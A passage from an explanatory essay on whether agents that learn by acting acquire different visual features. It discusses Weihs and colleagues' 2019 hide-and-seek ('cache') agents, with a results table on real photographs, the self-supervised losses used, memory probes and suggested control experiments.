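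The action loss here is again behavioural cloning. A demonstration specifies the correct movement for every image, while a reward only indicates how well the agent's own movements worked. Encoders trained on reward might also group scenes by movement, as PPO's did in the maze, but results from a robot model trained on demonstrations can't show whether they do.

### Learning to see by playing hide-and-seek

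*Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that act during training and learn from the results. They play cache, a version of hide-and-seek, in realistic simulated homes. One agent explores a room and hides an object there, such as a cup or a tomato. The other then has up to 500 steps to find it. To play well, the agents have to move around, open things, and judge what is visible from where. In rooms used for training, human players found 77% of the objects the agent had hidden, compared with 80% of those hidden by other people.

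Weihs and colleagues froze the game-trained image encoder and trained new networks on its features to predict, for example, the distance to each surface, the type of object, and which objects can be opened. On simulated images, the encoder beat an autoencoder trained on images from the same simulator, a network trained to classify the simulator's objects, and the encoder of an agent trained only to navigate. On four tasks it did about as well as an encoder trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs, and on two it did better.

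The next table gives the results on real photographs, which none of the networks except the ImageNet one had trained on.

| How the encoder learned | Scene type (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) | Walkable area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing hide-and-seek | 19.6 | 0.311 | 0.523 |
| Navigating | 6.3 | 0.377 | 0.408 |
| Autoencoder | 9.2 | 0.408 | 0.366 |
| Classifying simulated objects | 2.3 | 0.390 | 0.317 |
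| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 41.1 | 0.270 | 0.605 |

The game-trained encoder came second on every task, so features learned through acting are not necessarily narrow. The navigation agent also acted, but its encoder did much worse. Weihs and colleagues credit the richer experience the game provides.

The navigation results hint at grouping by use. The navigation encoder was better than the autoencoder at predicting depth and walkable floor but worse at naming the type of scene. An agent crossing a room needs to know where the floor is free, and it may not need to know whether the room is an office. However, the two encoders differed in both their losses and how their images were gathered, so the pattern is only suggestive.

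The game-trained encoder learned from self-supervised tasks as well as reward. Early in the project, Weihs and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone could not produce good image features, because its gradients were too noisy to train the encoder's many layers. They therefore stored images from before and after each action and trained the encoder on several tasks, such as predicting the second image, inferring the action, and judging whether the action would succeed. They describe these tasks as critical to the quality of the features. Not every agent has this problem, since Wijmans and colleagues trained a ResNet encoder with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

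A passive network could learn all of those tasks from a recording of the game. To control for this, one could train a fresh copy of the encoder on the agent's stored images and actions, with the same self-supervised losses but no policy or value loss. If the copy's features were just as good, the reward gradient would have contributed nothing directly, though the game could still have helped by producing varied images. Training another copy on recordings of an agent that moves at random would test that possibility.

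Weihs and colleagues also tested the agent's memory, the recurrent network that combines images over time. A linear probe on its output classified whether an object was inside or behind another one with 71.5% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the next best network. It located an object that had just passed out of sight with 64% accuracy, compared with 59.6%, and classified whether the previous view had more free space than the current one with 85% accuracy. Hiding and seeking require these kinds of distinction. However, they are properties of the whole agent, and the image encoder alone could not represent something no longer in view.

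All these tests measure what the features contain, but not which scenes the agent treats as alike. An encoder could pass them all and still group rooms by how hard it would be to find a cup in them. To detect that, someone would have to compare the encoder's similarities between rooms with those of a passive encoder trained on the same images, and check whether the differences correlate with the quality of the hiding places.
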